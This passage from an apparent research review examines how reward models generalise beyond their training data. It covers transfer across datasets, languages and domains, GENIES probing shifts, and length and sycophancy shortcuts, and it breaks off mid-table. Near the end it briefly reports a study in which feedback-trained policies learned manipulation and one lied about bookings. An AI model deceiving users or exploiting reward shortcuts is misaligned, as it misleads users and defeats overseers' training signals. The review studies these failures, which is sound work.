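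The small models also learned from original labels, so their results are informative too. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 74.0% on that dataset's test pairs and 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing. Across the helpfulness sets, moving from the small Llama to the large one added 3.6 points on familiar data and 6.1 on unfamiliar data. The Qwen gains were 1.4 and 2.9 points. On the harmlessness sets, the Llama gains on familiar and unfamiliar data were equal. A larger base model therefore seems to improve transfer at least as much as accuracy on familiar data, though not in every case. The larger Qwen model did slightly worse than the smaller one on the hard transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful.

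Differences in pairwise accuracy between reward models can widen when the models have to pick the best of several responses. The team tested Llama models trained on weak labels by giving them four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and checking how often they chose the best one. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The model trained on UltraFeedback chose correctly 53.6% of the time, against 45.2% for the one trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. These gaps of eight or nine points were larger than the gaps of six or seven points in pairwise accuracy.

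### Reward models implied by a policy

A policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) also implies a reward model, whose score for a response is

r(x, y) = β × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the model it started from. A response scores well if training made it more probable. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared these implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have a scoring head. They used three base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and trained each on one of three datasets: 22,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, 115,000 from HH-RLHF or 340,000 from UltraFeedback. They then tested each model on five other datasets. These are the accuracies averaged over the three base models:

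| Training data | Own test set, explicit | Own test set, implicit | Five other sets, explicit | Five other sets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On familiar data the two types performed about equally, with the explicit model winning 52% of the comparisons. On unfamiliar data the explicit model won more than 90%, by about three points on average and seven at most. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training source would have missed this difference.

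The team also repeated the move from Reddit posts to news, using summary comparisons that Stiennon's group had collected, and the explicit model again did better. This fits the coverage theory, but it fits less well with Razin and colleagues' finding that explicit models had a clear advantage on new wording but not on new subjects. Lin and colleagues' test sets mostly changed both at once, so the new wording may explain much of their result.

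Results on individual test sets vary far more than the averages. The explicit Gemma 2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4% on Chatbot Arena, while the one trained on Arena's own votes scored 74.1%. But on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older dataset, the UltraFeedback model scored 58.0% and the Arena model 54.2%, against 70.4% for a model trained on HH-RLHF itself. HH-RLHF was also difficult to transfer to in Le and colleagues' experiments. Nectar, one of the five test sets, is not fully independent of the training data because it takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

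Lin and colleagues also ran these models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The Arena model scored 37.7% on its safety questions, well below chance, and the HH-RLHF model scored 74.1%. Visitors to Arena presumably reward help far more often than refusals.

### From English to other languages

Language is an unusual case because translating a preference dataset leaves its topics and tasks unchanged. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined 86,000 English pairs from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on each version, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as base models, and tested them on translations of RewardBench.

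Models trained on English beat models trained on the target language by 3–4% on average. The table shows the English-trained model's lead in percentage points, first for Llama and then for Qwen.

| Test language | Average | Ordinary chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 / +2.6 | +7.2 / +2.0 | +6.9 / +5.4 |
| Italian | +6.0 / +3.2 | +7.6 / +6.1 | +9.4 / +3.2 |
| Korean | +4.3 / +4.3 | +0.2 / +2.3 | +12.9 / +12.2 |
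| Chinese | +4.6 / +2.8 | −14.0 / −11.1 | +26.7 / +16.9 |

Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage to the base model's internal representations. They fed each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how far its vectors for the different languages had collapsed into one direction. Training on English changed this measure least, and training on Korean changed it most. They think the multilingual base models already represent meaning well in all these languages, and that the best training data disturb those representations least.

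Translation errors may explain some of the result. The Llama model trained on Chinese scored 52.6% on Chinese reasoning questions, little better than guessing, while the one trained on the English originals scored 79.3%. RewardBench's reasoning section is mostly math and code, which machine translation can easily spoil. The experiment therefore shows that good English pairs beat machine-translated ones, but not that they beat pairs written and judged by Chinese speakers.

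Training on native pairs might improve the chat scores, which fell to 54.7% and 58.7% in Chinese for the English-trained models. Large English reward models also dropped substantially. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that the team tested without further training, fell from 90.4% in English to 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

For the course team, an English-only dataset seems to be a less serious limitation than one without constraints or refusals, as long as the base model knows the other languages. But because the team translated both answers in every pair, the results don't show whether an English-trained model would penalise a reply in the wrong language.

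### Mathematics as a narrow domain

Mathematics is the cleanest narrow domain researchers have studied, because its answers are right or wrong and annotators' tastes hardly matter. It also has large training sets. Most of this work uses process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the whole answer. These models learn from steps marked correct or incorrect rather than from preference pairs, but developers use both kinds of model to choose among several responses.

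*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five maths-trained process reward models on 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 worked solutions to each of about 2,060 questions. The baseline was a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. The reward models then weighted each solution's vote by the score of its lowest-scoring step. If nine solutions reach answer B with an average weight of 0.3, and seven reach C with an average weight of 0.6, C wins by 4.2 to 2.7. If the scores are unrelated to whether a solution is correct, the result stays close to the majority vote.

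The table gives the baseline accuracy and the points that each reward model added. Math-Shepherd was trained on automatically labelled steps, and the next two models were trained on PRM800K, about 800,000 steps labelled by people. The team made VersaPRM by training LlamaPRM800K further on all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
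| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +3.7 |

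The five maths-trained models added between 1.7 and 4.8 points in mathematics, but only 0.2 to 1.1 points across the other subjects. With about 150 questions per subject, one point is only one or two questions, so the individual figures for subjects such as law or history are unreliable. The overall pattern is much more reliable because it held for all five models. When Zeng and colleagues picked the highest-scoring solution without voting, the open-source maths models did no better outside mathematics than a majority vote.

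Outside mathematics, the best of the five maths models gained less than a third of what VersaPRM gained. VersaPRM's larger gain shows that a reward model can help with these questions, so the maths models' small gains can't be explained by a general limit on what reward models can do there.

#### A better result on code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, reached a more positive conclusion. They trained two process reward models from Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematics and one on programming, and used each to pick the best of eight programs for the two Coder models and the best of four for QwQ. The figures below are averages over four programming benchmarks.

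| Model writing the programs | Single attempt | Majority vote | Maths-trained reward model | Code-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

In the 12 separate comparisons behind these averages, the maths-trained model beat the code-trained one eight times, lost twice and tied twice. The team built its maths data from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd and kept only the steps on which several language models agreed about the error. For the code data, a language model wrote the solutions and a language model labelled them. The code-trained model may therefore have had worse labels, so these results don't show that maths is better preparation for judging code than code is. The comparison with majority voting is more reliable, and the maths-trained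 model gained between one and five points over it in a domain absent from its reward training.

#### Uneven gains from maths steps

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on a mixture of roughly 40% general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. One version had only a final label for each solution, while the other also had labels for the intermediate steps of the maths problems. Comparing the two shows how far the benefit of maths step labels spreads, though neither was a maths-only model.

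The maths step labels helped the reward model choose the best of 64 solutions on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Results on other tasks were inconsistent. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the labels improved the choice of programs on LiveCodeBench but worsened the choice of answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a 32-billion-parameter model, they worsened the choice on LiveCodeBench and improved it on GPQA. Hou and colleagues recommend collecting step labels for every task that matters. They did not use the step-trained model for policy training because they doubted that it would generalise.

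### Explaining the disagreement

The target tasks probably account for much of the difference. A program and a proof both consist of exact steps, and one wrong step usually ruins the result. A legal answer can fail because its author misremembers a rule, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal that. The VersaPRM results partly support this, because physics and chemistry benefited more than philosophy.

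Subject labels are a poor measure of how close two domains are, though. Computer science scores rose very little with most of the maths models, while business scores rose by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Many of the business questions probably require a calculation, while a multiple-choice question about computer science may only require recalling a fact. If so, the type of reasoning matters more than the subject. Training a reward model on statistics problems would then help it more with physics problems than with essays about the history of statistics.

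Chen and colleagues also started from a larger base model, with 72 billion parameters compared with 7 or 8 billion in the VersaPRM tests. Le and colleagues' results suggest that a larger base can help transfer. The base model's knowledge matters too, because a reward model can't spot a false statement about contract law if its base model has never learned the law. When Zeng and colleagues gave the same 14-subject training to a reward model built on Qwen-2.5-Math, it did worse than the one built on Llama, which they attributed to Qwen-2.5-Math's weaker general knowledge.

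Results also vary with the step labels, even within mathematics. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model on three sets of labelled maths steps and tested how well each version could find the first error in a solution. The scores below, out of 100, combine accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy on faulty ones.

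| Training labels | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, labelled by people | 34.0 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 |
| Math-Shepherd, automatic | 48.9 | 34.1 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| Epic50k, automatic with a stricter rule | 55.6 | 36.1 | 20.2 | 30.0 |

The usual way to label steps automatically is to have a language model continue from each step several times and mark the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. But a capable model sometimes recovers from an earlier mistake, so this method marks some wrong steps as correct. For Epic50k, Sun and colleagues instead measured how much each step changed the chance of success, and marked it wrong if it cut that chance by half or more. Their set of 50,000 steps beat Math-Shepherd, which is several times larger, on all four tests. The human labels did best on the hard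 problems and worst on the easy ones. So reward models trained on mathematics can differ widely in ability, and how a team labels its data can matter as much for transfer as the subject.

Finally, majority voting is a weaker baseline for code than for multiple-choice questions, because correct programs seldom match word for word, while correct multiple-choice answers always do. Part of the apparent success on code may come from this weaker baseline.

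No experiment has yet separated these explanations. Testing Chen and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter maths model on law and philosophy questions could help do so. If it did well, the base model would be the more likely cause, and if it failed, the similarity between the training and test tasks would be.

### What VersaPRM gained from other subjects

To make VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues took 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions from outside their test set, at most 500 per subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with the correct answer in its prompt, looked for the first bad step. This produced 84,098 labelled solutions. The team checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the labels were right, close to the roughly 80% they cite for PRM800K.

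The fairest measure of the new data's effect is the difference between VersaPRM and LlamaPRM800K, the model it started from. Accuracy rose by 7.0 points in law, 5.7 in chemistry, 3.8 in philosophy and 3.6 in biology, but by only 0.8 in history. It also rose by 3.5 points in mathematics.

Unlike the maths models, VersaPRM was trained on questions in the benchmark's own style, which could explain its better results. To test this, the team trained two more versions of LlamaPRM800K on equal amounts of the new data, one using only the maths questions and the other a random selection from all subjects. The mixed version did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics too. Both versions had the same training on the format, so the variety of subjects must have contributed to the difference.

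The earlier maths training did no apparent harm. An ordinary Llama model trained directly on the 14 subjects, without that earlier training, did about as well outside maths and worse within it. A team that already has a good narrow dataset can probably keep it and add to it.

### What transfer scores leave open

Suppose a reward model trained on the course pairs scores 80% on a set of cookery questions. It might have learned to prefer the answer that follows the instruction, with errors on one pair in five. Or it might always prefer the more polished answer, and that answer follows the instruction in 80% of the pairs. Both models would get the same transfer score, but on the pairs where the more polished answer doesn't follow the instruction, the first would still be right about 80% of the time and the second would always be wrong.

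Real datasets share features that could produce such a result. In all three of Le and colleagues' helpfulness sets, the preferred response is the longer one in 56–59% of pairs. Length alone predicts preference too weakly to explain accuracies above 70%, but a model could combine it with tone, layout and other shared features. In the three harmlessness sets, the preferred response is the longer one in only 34–43% of pairs, so a preference for longer responses would transfer well among the helpfulness sets but badly from them to the harmlessness sets.

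Chen and colleagues looked for the feature that carried over from mathematics to code. Using a measure based on a language model's gradients, they found that the maths solutions and programs their reward model selected were more alike than the unselected ones (30.95 against 26.75 on their scale). This similarity doesn't establish that the shared feature was correctness. In one example, the reward model gave higher scores to passages that reconsidered earlier reasoning, which often accompanies a correct answer but can also appear in a wrong solution.

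Lin and colleagues' RewardBench results give the clearest sign that this matters. RewardBench divides its chat pairs into easy and hard ones, and in many of the hard pairs the worse answer looks better at first glance. The Gemma 2B model trained on UltraFeedback, which had matched the Arena-trained model on Arena's own test pairs, scored 95.8% on the easy pairs but 46.6% on the hard ones, where guessing would score 50% on average. The models trained on HH-RLHF and Arena scored about 89% and 90% on the easy pairs, and 40% and 36% on the hard ones.

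## Tests of what a reward model has learned from limited data

A reward model can do well on new topics without having learned to judge instruction-following. A toy experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows how. The task is to pick the odd one out of five foods, and every training example uses the same food group, for instance four fruits and one item that isn't a fruit. The rule "pick whatever isn't a fruit" gives the right answer on all of these examples. It doesn't help with four vegetables and one item that isn't a vegetable, and on tests like this the trained reward models often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

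Machine learning has several well-known failures of this kind. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a game-playing agent that earned a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. They also mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. More data of the same kind would not have exposed either problem. To find the agent's failure, someone had to test it with the coin in a different place.

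### How GENIES works

Clymer and colleagues made an early and unusually thorough attempt to test whether reward models learn instruction-following or something that merely correlates with it in the training data. They developed their testbed, GENIES, from 69 distribution shifts, each with a source dataset for training a reward model and a target dataset for testing it. Their main base model was Meta's LLaMA-30B, now several generations old, and each source dataset supplied about 650 pairs, fewer than the course team would have.

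In most of the datasets, it is clear that only one of the two responses follows the instruction. ChatGPT wrote much of the material. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with the labels 94% of the time on average, but only 61% of the time on a dataset where the task is to pick which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes.

The team calls most of the shifts "extreme". These change the material a great deal but aren't designed to mislead the reward model. It might be trained on Python problems and tested on US history, or go from easy questions to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The remaining shifts are "probing". In their target data, following the instruction conflicts with something that usually accompanies a good answer, such as accuracy, agreeableness or a certain length.

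Two measures summarise the results:

Elicitation = S / T

Differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the reward model's accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is the accuracy it can reach with the target's own data. Z is the accuracy of the untuned language model, which picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability. Elicitation is the transfer score used earlier. If the untuned model scores 63% in the example with 72% accuracy after transfer and 90% with the target's own data, differential elicitation is (72 − 63) / 90, or 10%. Most of the apparent transfer was therefore present before any preference training.

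### Strong transfer, weak judgement

Narrow training appeared to work very well on the extreme shifts, where average elicitation was about 85%. A reward model trained only on Python problems reached 84% accuracy and 87% elicitation on US history questions. Another, trained on ordinary Python, reached 96% elicitation on problems in an altered version of the language.

The average on the probing shifts was 53%. The best-known of these shifts uses $100 prompts, which offer the responder money to disobey. After training on a general mixture of instructions and exam questions, the reward model preferred the disobedient response in about half of these pairs, so it no longer reliably favoured following the instruction, though it hadn't learned to favour disobedience either.

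The team also tested some single-domain reward models on probing targets, which comes closer to the course team's situation. The table compares those results with the accuracy of the model trained on general instructions, which was calculated from that model's differential elicitation.

| Probing target | Single-domain training | General instructions | Untuned model | Target's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
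| Ignore a reward for disobeying | 46% (maths) | 50% | 48% | 92% |
| Reject common misconceptions | 59% (Python) | 64% | 41% | 94% |
| Give a wrong answer when asked for one | 42% (Python) | 10% | 18% | 95% |
| Don't mimic the user's errors | 94% (visual puzzles) | 42% | 52% | 97% |

General training data did not reliably help. The general model was slightly ahead on two of the targets, but a single-domain model beat it by a wide margin on the other two. The general mixture probably taught a strong preference for accurate, agreeable answers, which leads to errors when the prompt asks for a wrong answer or the user is mistaken. Python problems and visual puzzles show less of that preference. These results are somewhat encouraging for a team with narrow data, but other single-domain results were very poor. A model trained on US history scored 12% when prompts asked for unhelpful answers, and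 one trained on visual puzzles scored 13% on trick questions that people tend to get wrong by answering too quickly.

In the starkest failure, the team trained a reward model on general instructions where the better response was always shorter, then tested it where the better response was always longer. Its accuracy was close to zero. Both sets had the same kinds of topics and tasks, so the failure came entirely from the correlation between brevity and quality in the source data, like the one between length and correctness in the linear example.

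Clymer and colleagues also mixed a few target pairs into the training data. For most of the shifts they tried this on, six pairs out of 650 completely changed the outcome. But the length shortcut persisted even when 10% of the training pairs contradicted it. The training loss still fell almost to zero, so the model may have memorised those pairs and kept the shortcut.

T is above 90% on every target in the table, which suggests that the base LLaMA-30B could already represent the right distinction and that the failures occurred because the source data did not elicit it. But training on a target can also teach a model something new. A smaller LLaMA reached 99% on a set of ordering puzzles after tuning, and the team suspects that it had learned a procedure for solving them. This possibility weakens a high T as evidence that the base model already had a concept of instruction-following.

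Some of the methods the team tried read a concept directly from the model's internal activations instead of fine-tuning the model in the usual way. On the 15 difficult shifts in the final benchmark, the best of these methods averaged 12% differential elicitation, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and a ceiling of about 48%. On six of the 15, it did no better than guessing or only barely better.

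### The search for a cause

A reward model's accuracy on a new target correlated strongly with the untuned model's (r = 0.7), and the two tended to get the same pairs wrong. The reward model chose the response to which the untuned model assigned a higher probability on 70% of target pairs, but it chose the response that followed the instruction on only 66%.

If the untuned model were right 60% of the time and the errors were unrelated, the two would agree on about 53% of pairs by chance. The observed agreement of 70% is well above that. The set-up does not guarantee this agreement, because the scoring head starts with random weights and swapping the labels in the training data would reverse its preferences.

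The data don't support the explanation that both versions did well on some targets because those targets were easier for LLaMA. T was close to 100% on most targets and had almost no correlation with the reward model's accuracy.

Another possibility is that the reward models had learned to prefer predictable text. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. There are more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so good answers tend to have lower perplexity. In the source datasets, picking the response with lower perplexity gave the right answer 78% of the time for extreme shifts and 67% for probing shifts, so the reward models could have used perplexity as a shortcut.

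Clymer and colleagues tested in two ways whether reward models use perplexity as a shortcut. If they do, their mistakes should match the untuned model's most closely when low perplexity best predicted the preferred response in their training data. This relationship was weak (r = 0.2). The team then trained reward models on datasets where the more predictable response was usually the wrong one. A model relying on perplexity should have learned to prefer surprising text, and so done badly on targets where the untuned model did well. Instead, the correlation between the two models' performance disappeared without turning negative. These extra datasets were quite narrow, and in some of them the preferred responses repeated the same words, which offered an easier shortcut. The perplexity explanation therefore remains possible but weakly supported.

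The last of the three explanations GENIES suggests is that fine-tuning picks up whatever was prominent in the pretraining text. Internet text contains many helpful, agreeable people and fewer who scrupulously follow odd instructions, so a reward model might pick up the helpful persona. It could then resemble the untuned model without tracking perplexity at all. This explanation seems the most plausible of the three, though the paper offers little evidence for it.

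Later work on newer base models gives it some support. Christian and colleagues traced the differing values of their Llama and Gemma reward models to the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the same words before any preference training. When they trained both on the same 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped closing. They also found a large gap between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although the training method for those models is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. These results show that base-model leanings persist, but not that they cause failures of instruction-following.

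### Scale

As base models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, the tuned models transferred better across extreme shifts, and their accuracy improved faster than that of the untuned models. Transfer across probing shifts did not improve on average.

The larger the model, the more its mistakes overlapped with those of the untuned model, so larger models don't seem to depend less on perplexity. A simpler explanation is that the same features are useful under one kind of shift and misleading under the other. When a reward model moves from Python to history, it can use anything that accompanies good answers, and a larger model is better at recognising accuracy and relevance in an unfamiliar subject. On a probing target, those features point to the wrong response, so recognising them more reliably doesn't help. Clymer and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

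The accuracy of small models was a good predictor of the accuracy of large ones. Across the 69 shifts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with that of the 30-billion-parameter version. A team with little computing power could therefore check a small model for shortcuts first. However, all the models in this comparison were within a factor of ten in size.

### What reward models memorise

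GENIES examines the finished reward model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined which training pairs the model has to memorise and which it can get right by applying a general rule. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is defined for each pair as

memorisation = [average P(correct) when the pair is in training] − [average P(correct) when it is held out]

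P(correct) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. Suppose it averages 0.95 when the model has trained on the pair and 0.40 when it hasn't. Memorisation is the difference, 0.55, and the rules learned from other pairs give the wrong answer. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, training on the pair made little difference.

The team used two datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and the English part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, with each pair included in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each annotator's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from training pairs and apply them to held-out ones. The base model was Llama-3.2-1B, and a smaller run with the 3-billion-parameter version gave similar results. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 63% for PRISM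 and 69% for Community Alignment.

Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small network to predict P(correct) from 84 features of the responses and what the datasets recorded about annotators and models. The table shows how much each group of features changed the prediction on average.

| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community, in training | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
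| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| How strongly people preferred the winner | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Who the annotator was | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Much of the reward models' memorisation was of easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one response. Ideally, the models would learn a rule for those and memorise the difficult cases. Instead, they widened the score gap on pairs they already ranked correctly, which lowers the training loss but teaches them little. For PRISM, this is partly because the team's loss function was designed to produce larger gaps where annotators had stronger preferences. Community Alignment doesn't record strength of preference, so the team had to estimate it from prompts that several people had answered.

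The reward models also memorised quirks of how each dataset was collected. Those trained on PRISM learned to favour the style of some of its 21 language models over others. They tended to misjudge pairs in which a usually popular language model lost, unless they had trained on those pairs. In Community Alignment, accuracy on held-out pairs was much lower for annotators with no education beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these annotators and the others in their English or the topics they raised, but nearly all of them had joined during a second round of recruitment.

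Finally, the reward models applied simple rules too widely. Length and complexity affected their scores for unseen pairs about twice as much as their scores for training pairs. The models readily favoured responses that complied with a request, but had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. The course pairs contain no refusals, so a reward model trained on them would have no such cases to memorise.

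These findings are associations, and the features explain only between a third and two-thirds of the variation. The individual estimates are also noisy, with five held-out runs per pair. Still, the findings suggest why the length shortcut persists in GENIES. A model can fit every exception in its training data and still apply the shortcut to an unfamiliar pair.

The course team avoids one of these problems by generating both answers with the same model. Taking every preferred answer from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model would save the cost of labelling, but *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that pairs from a single combination of models carry more signals unrelated to quality than pairs from a varied pool. The paper's experiments used direct preference optimisation, but a reward model with a scoring head could pick up the same signals.

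### Tests on newer reward models

LLaMA-30B is an old model, and newer models might not share its failures. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five released reward models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2. All five were trained on much broader data than any single domain could supply.

Their sycophancy test is the closest to the probing shifts. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. A reward model that has learned to reward correctness should still score the correct answer highest when the suggestion is wrong.

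| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

User disagreement caused even the best of these models to stop ranking its original top answer first about a quarter of the time. This confirms the main result of GENIES on current base models, though the failures are less severe and scale seems to matter more. The two Qwen models share a training pipeline, and the larger one favored mistaken users' views about half as often. Training matters too, since the AllenAI and Skywork models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama differ by 27 points.

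Fein and colleagues tested for length bias by having a language model pad out correct answers to school maths problems. The older DeBERTa model, which performed at chance on answers of normal length, strongly preferred the padded answers to wrong ones. Several newer models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. All five models also penalised hedging. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

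The results on probability are harder to compare with GENIES. Fein and colleagues found only weak correlations, around 0.1 on average, between a reward model's scores and the probabilities that particular language models assigned to the responses. But they first subtracted the probabilities that other language models assigned to the same text. This isolates a preference for one model's style and removes any general preference for predictable text, which is what Clymer's team had suspected. The low figure therefore isn't evidence against the perplexity explanation.

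In *RM-Distiller* (2026), an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model performed very poorly on EvalBiasBench, a test made of pairs with misleading surface features. This supports the same conclusion as the sycophancy results.

#### Deleting the question

A more direct test is to remove the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish features of the response alone, such as length and style, from features that depend on the prompt and response together. Instruction-following depends on both, because nobody can tell whether an answer obeys a word limit without knowing the limit. A reward model that ranks responses the same way with the prompt deleted can't be judging instruction-following.

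Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models for mathematics by deleting the question from their input. A 7-billion-parameter language model averaged 64.4% on four benchmarks with a single attempt. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 attempts raised the average to 66.5%, or to 66.1% with the question deleted, so most of the gain didn't depend on the question. With only four attempts, deleting the question had a larger effect, reducing the gain from 1.8 points to 0.9.

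This is weaker evidence against the reward models than it seems, because a worked solution usually restates the problem's numbers, which lets the model recover much of the question from the answer. When Xu and colleagues kept the question but changed its numbers, the scores shifted far more than when they deleted it, so the reward models do compare the question with the answer. They seem to check whether all the text they are given is consistent, which works well for mathematics. It would work badly for a constraint such as "under 50 words", because an answer that breaks the constraint seldom mentions it.

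The course team could run the same check in an afternoon. If accuracy on held-out statistics pairs barely falls when the questions are missing, the reward model has probably learned what a good statistics answer looks like. That may be enough for ranking answers to next year's students, but it would be a bad sign for any other use.

### Are the probing examples contrived?

Clymer's team wrote many of the probing examples to make models fail, and chose the final 15 shifts partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them. The tests also include situations that rarely occur in practice, such as a user offering a chatbot $100 to type in capitals. The 53% average therefore does not measure how often a reward model would be wrong in normal use. Developers who only want to rank answers to everyday questions can reasonably give more weight to the extreme shifts.

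The usual reply is that training pushes a policy toward unusual cases, so a flaw that is rare in a test set can become common in the policy's output. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives an example with simulated users. Training never repeated a starting situation, so the policies had to learn general ways of earning good feedback, and some of what they learned carried over to quite different tasks. One policy trained in an advice setting consistently lied about bookings in another setting.

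This reply is strong for some of the probing examples and weak for others. A policy controls its responses but not its prompts, so the $100 failures matter only if users offer it money, perhaps to cause trouble. It can make any answer longer, shorter, more confident or more agreeable, and it will do so if the reward model scores such answers higher. Prompts in which the user is mistaken or asks for something unusual are also ordinary. The failures on length, hedging and sycophancy should therefore worry a developer much more than the $100 failures.

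Even the tests that use bribes have some diagnostic value. They distinguish a reward model that scores responses on whether they follow the instruction from one that scores them on something correlated with that, which another thousand ordinary pairs might not do. Moving the coin in CoinRun is useful for the same reason.

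## Experiments on breadth, volume and label quality

A reward model that overrates long or flattering responses may have been trained on too few topics, too few pairs or too many bad labels. Each cause has a different remedy, and a small team can't pay for all three. Several research groups have varied the training data while keeping the base model fixed, but few varied only one factor at a time.

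### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tried to explain why open reward models that did well on one benchmark often did badly on others. They suspected the preference datasets, many of which they considered too narrow, labelled only by language models, or poorly checked. In response, they assembled SynPref-40M, which contains 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They curated 26 million of these pairs and used them to train eight reward models with at most 8 billion parameters each.

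The curation had two stages. In the first, fewer than 20 annotators labelled pairs under a strict protocol, and the team tested its current reward model against their labels. Each of these pairs then served as a query for finding similar pairs in an unverified pool. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotators' choice, the number of pairs retrieved was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

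Eight similar pairs were therefore added for each pair the reward model got wrong, four for each pair it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The second stage was automated. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified labels, then kept pairs from the rest of the pool if their existing labels agreed with that model and with either the first-stage reward model or the language-model judges.

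In an early 16-million-pair version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no gain over a model trained on the initial seed set of about 80,000. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The curated pairs came from an unusually wide range of sources and also had better labels, so breadth, label quality or both could explain that win. The team's comparison of curation methods separates the two more clearly. Every version drew on the same growing pool of pairs and differed only in how the labels were treated. The figures are average benchmark scores.

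| Treatment of the labels | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
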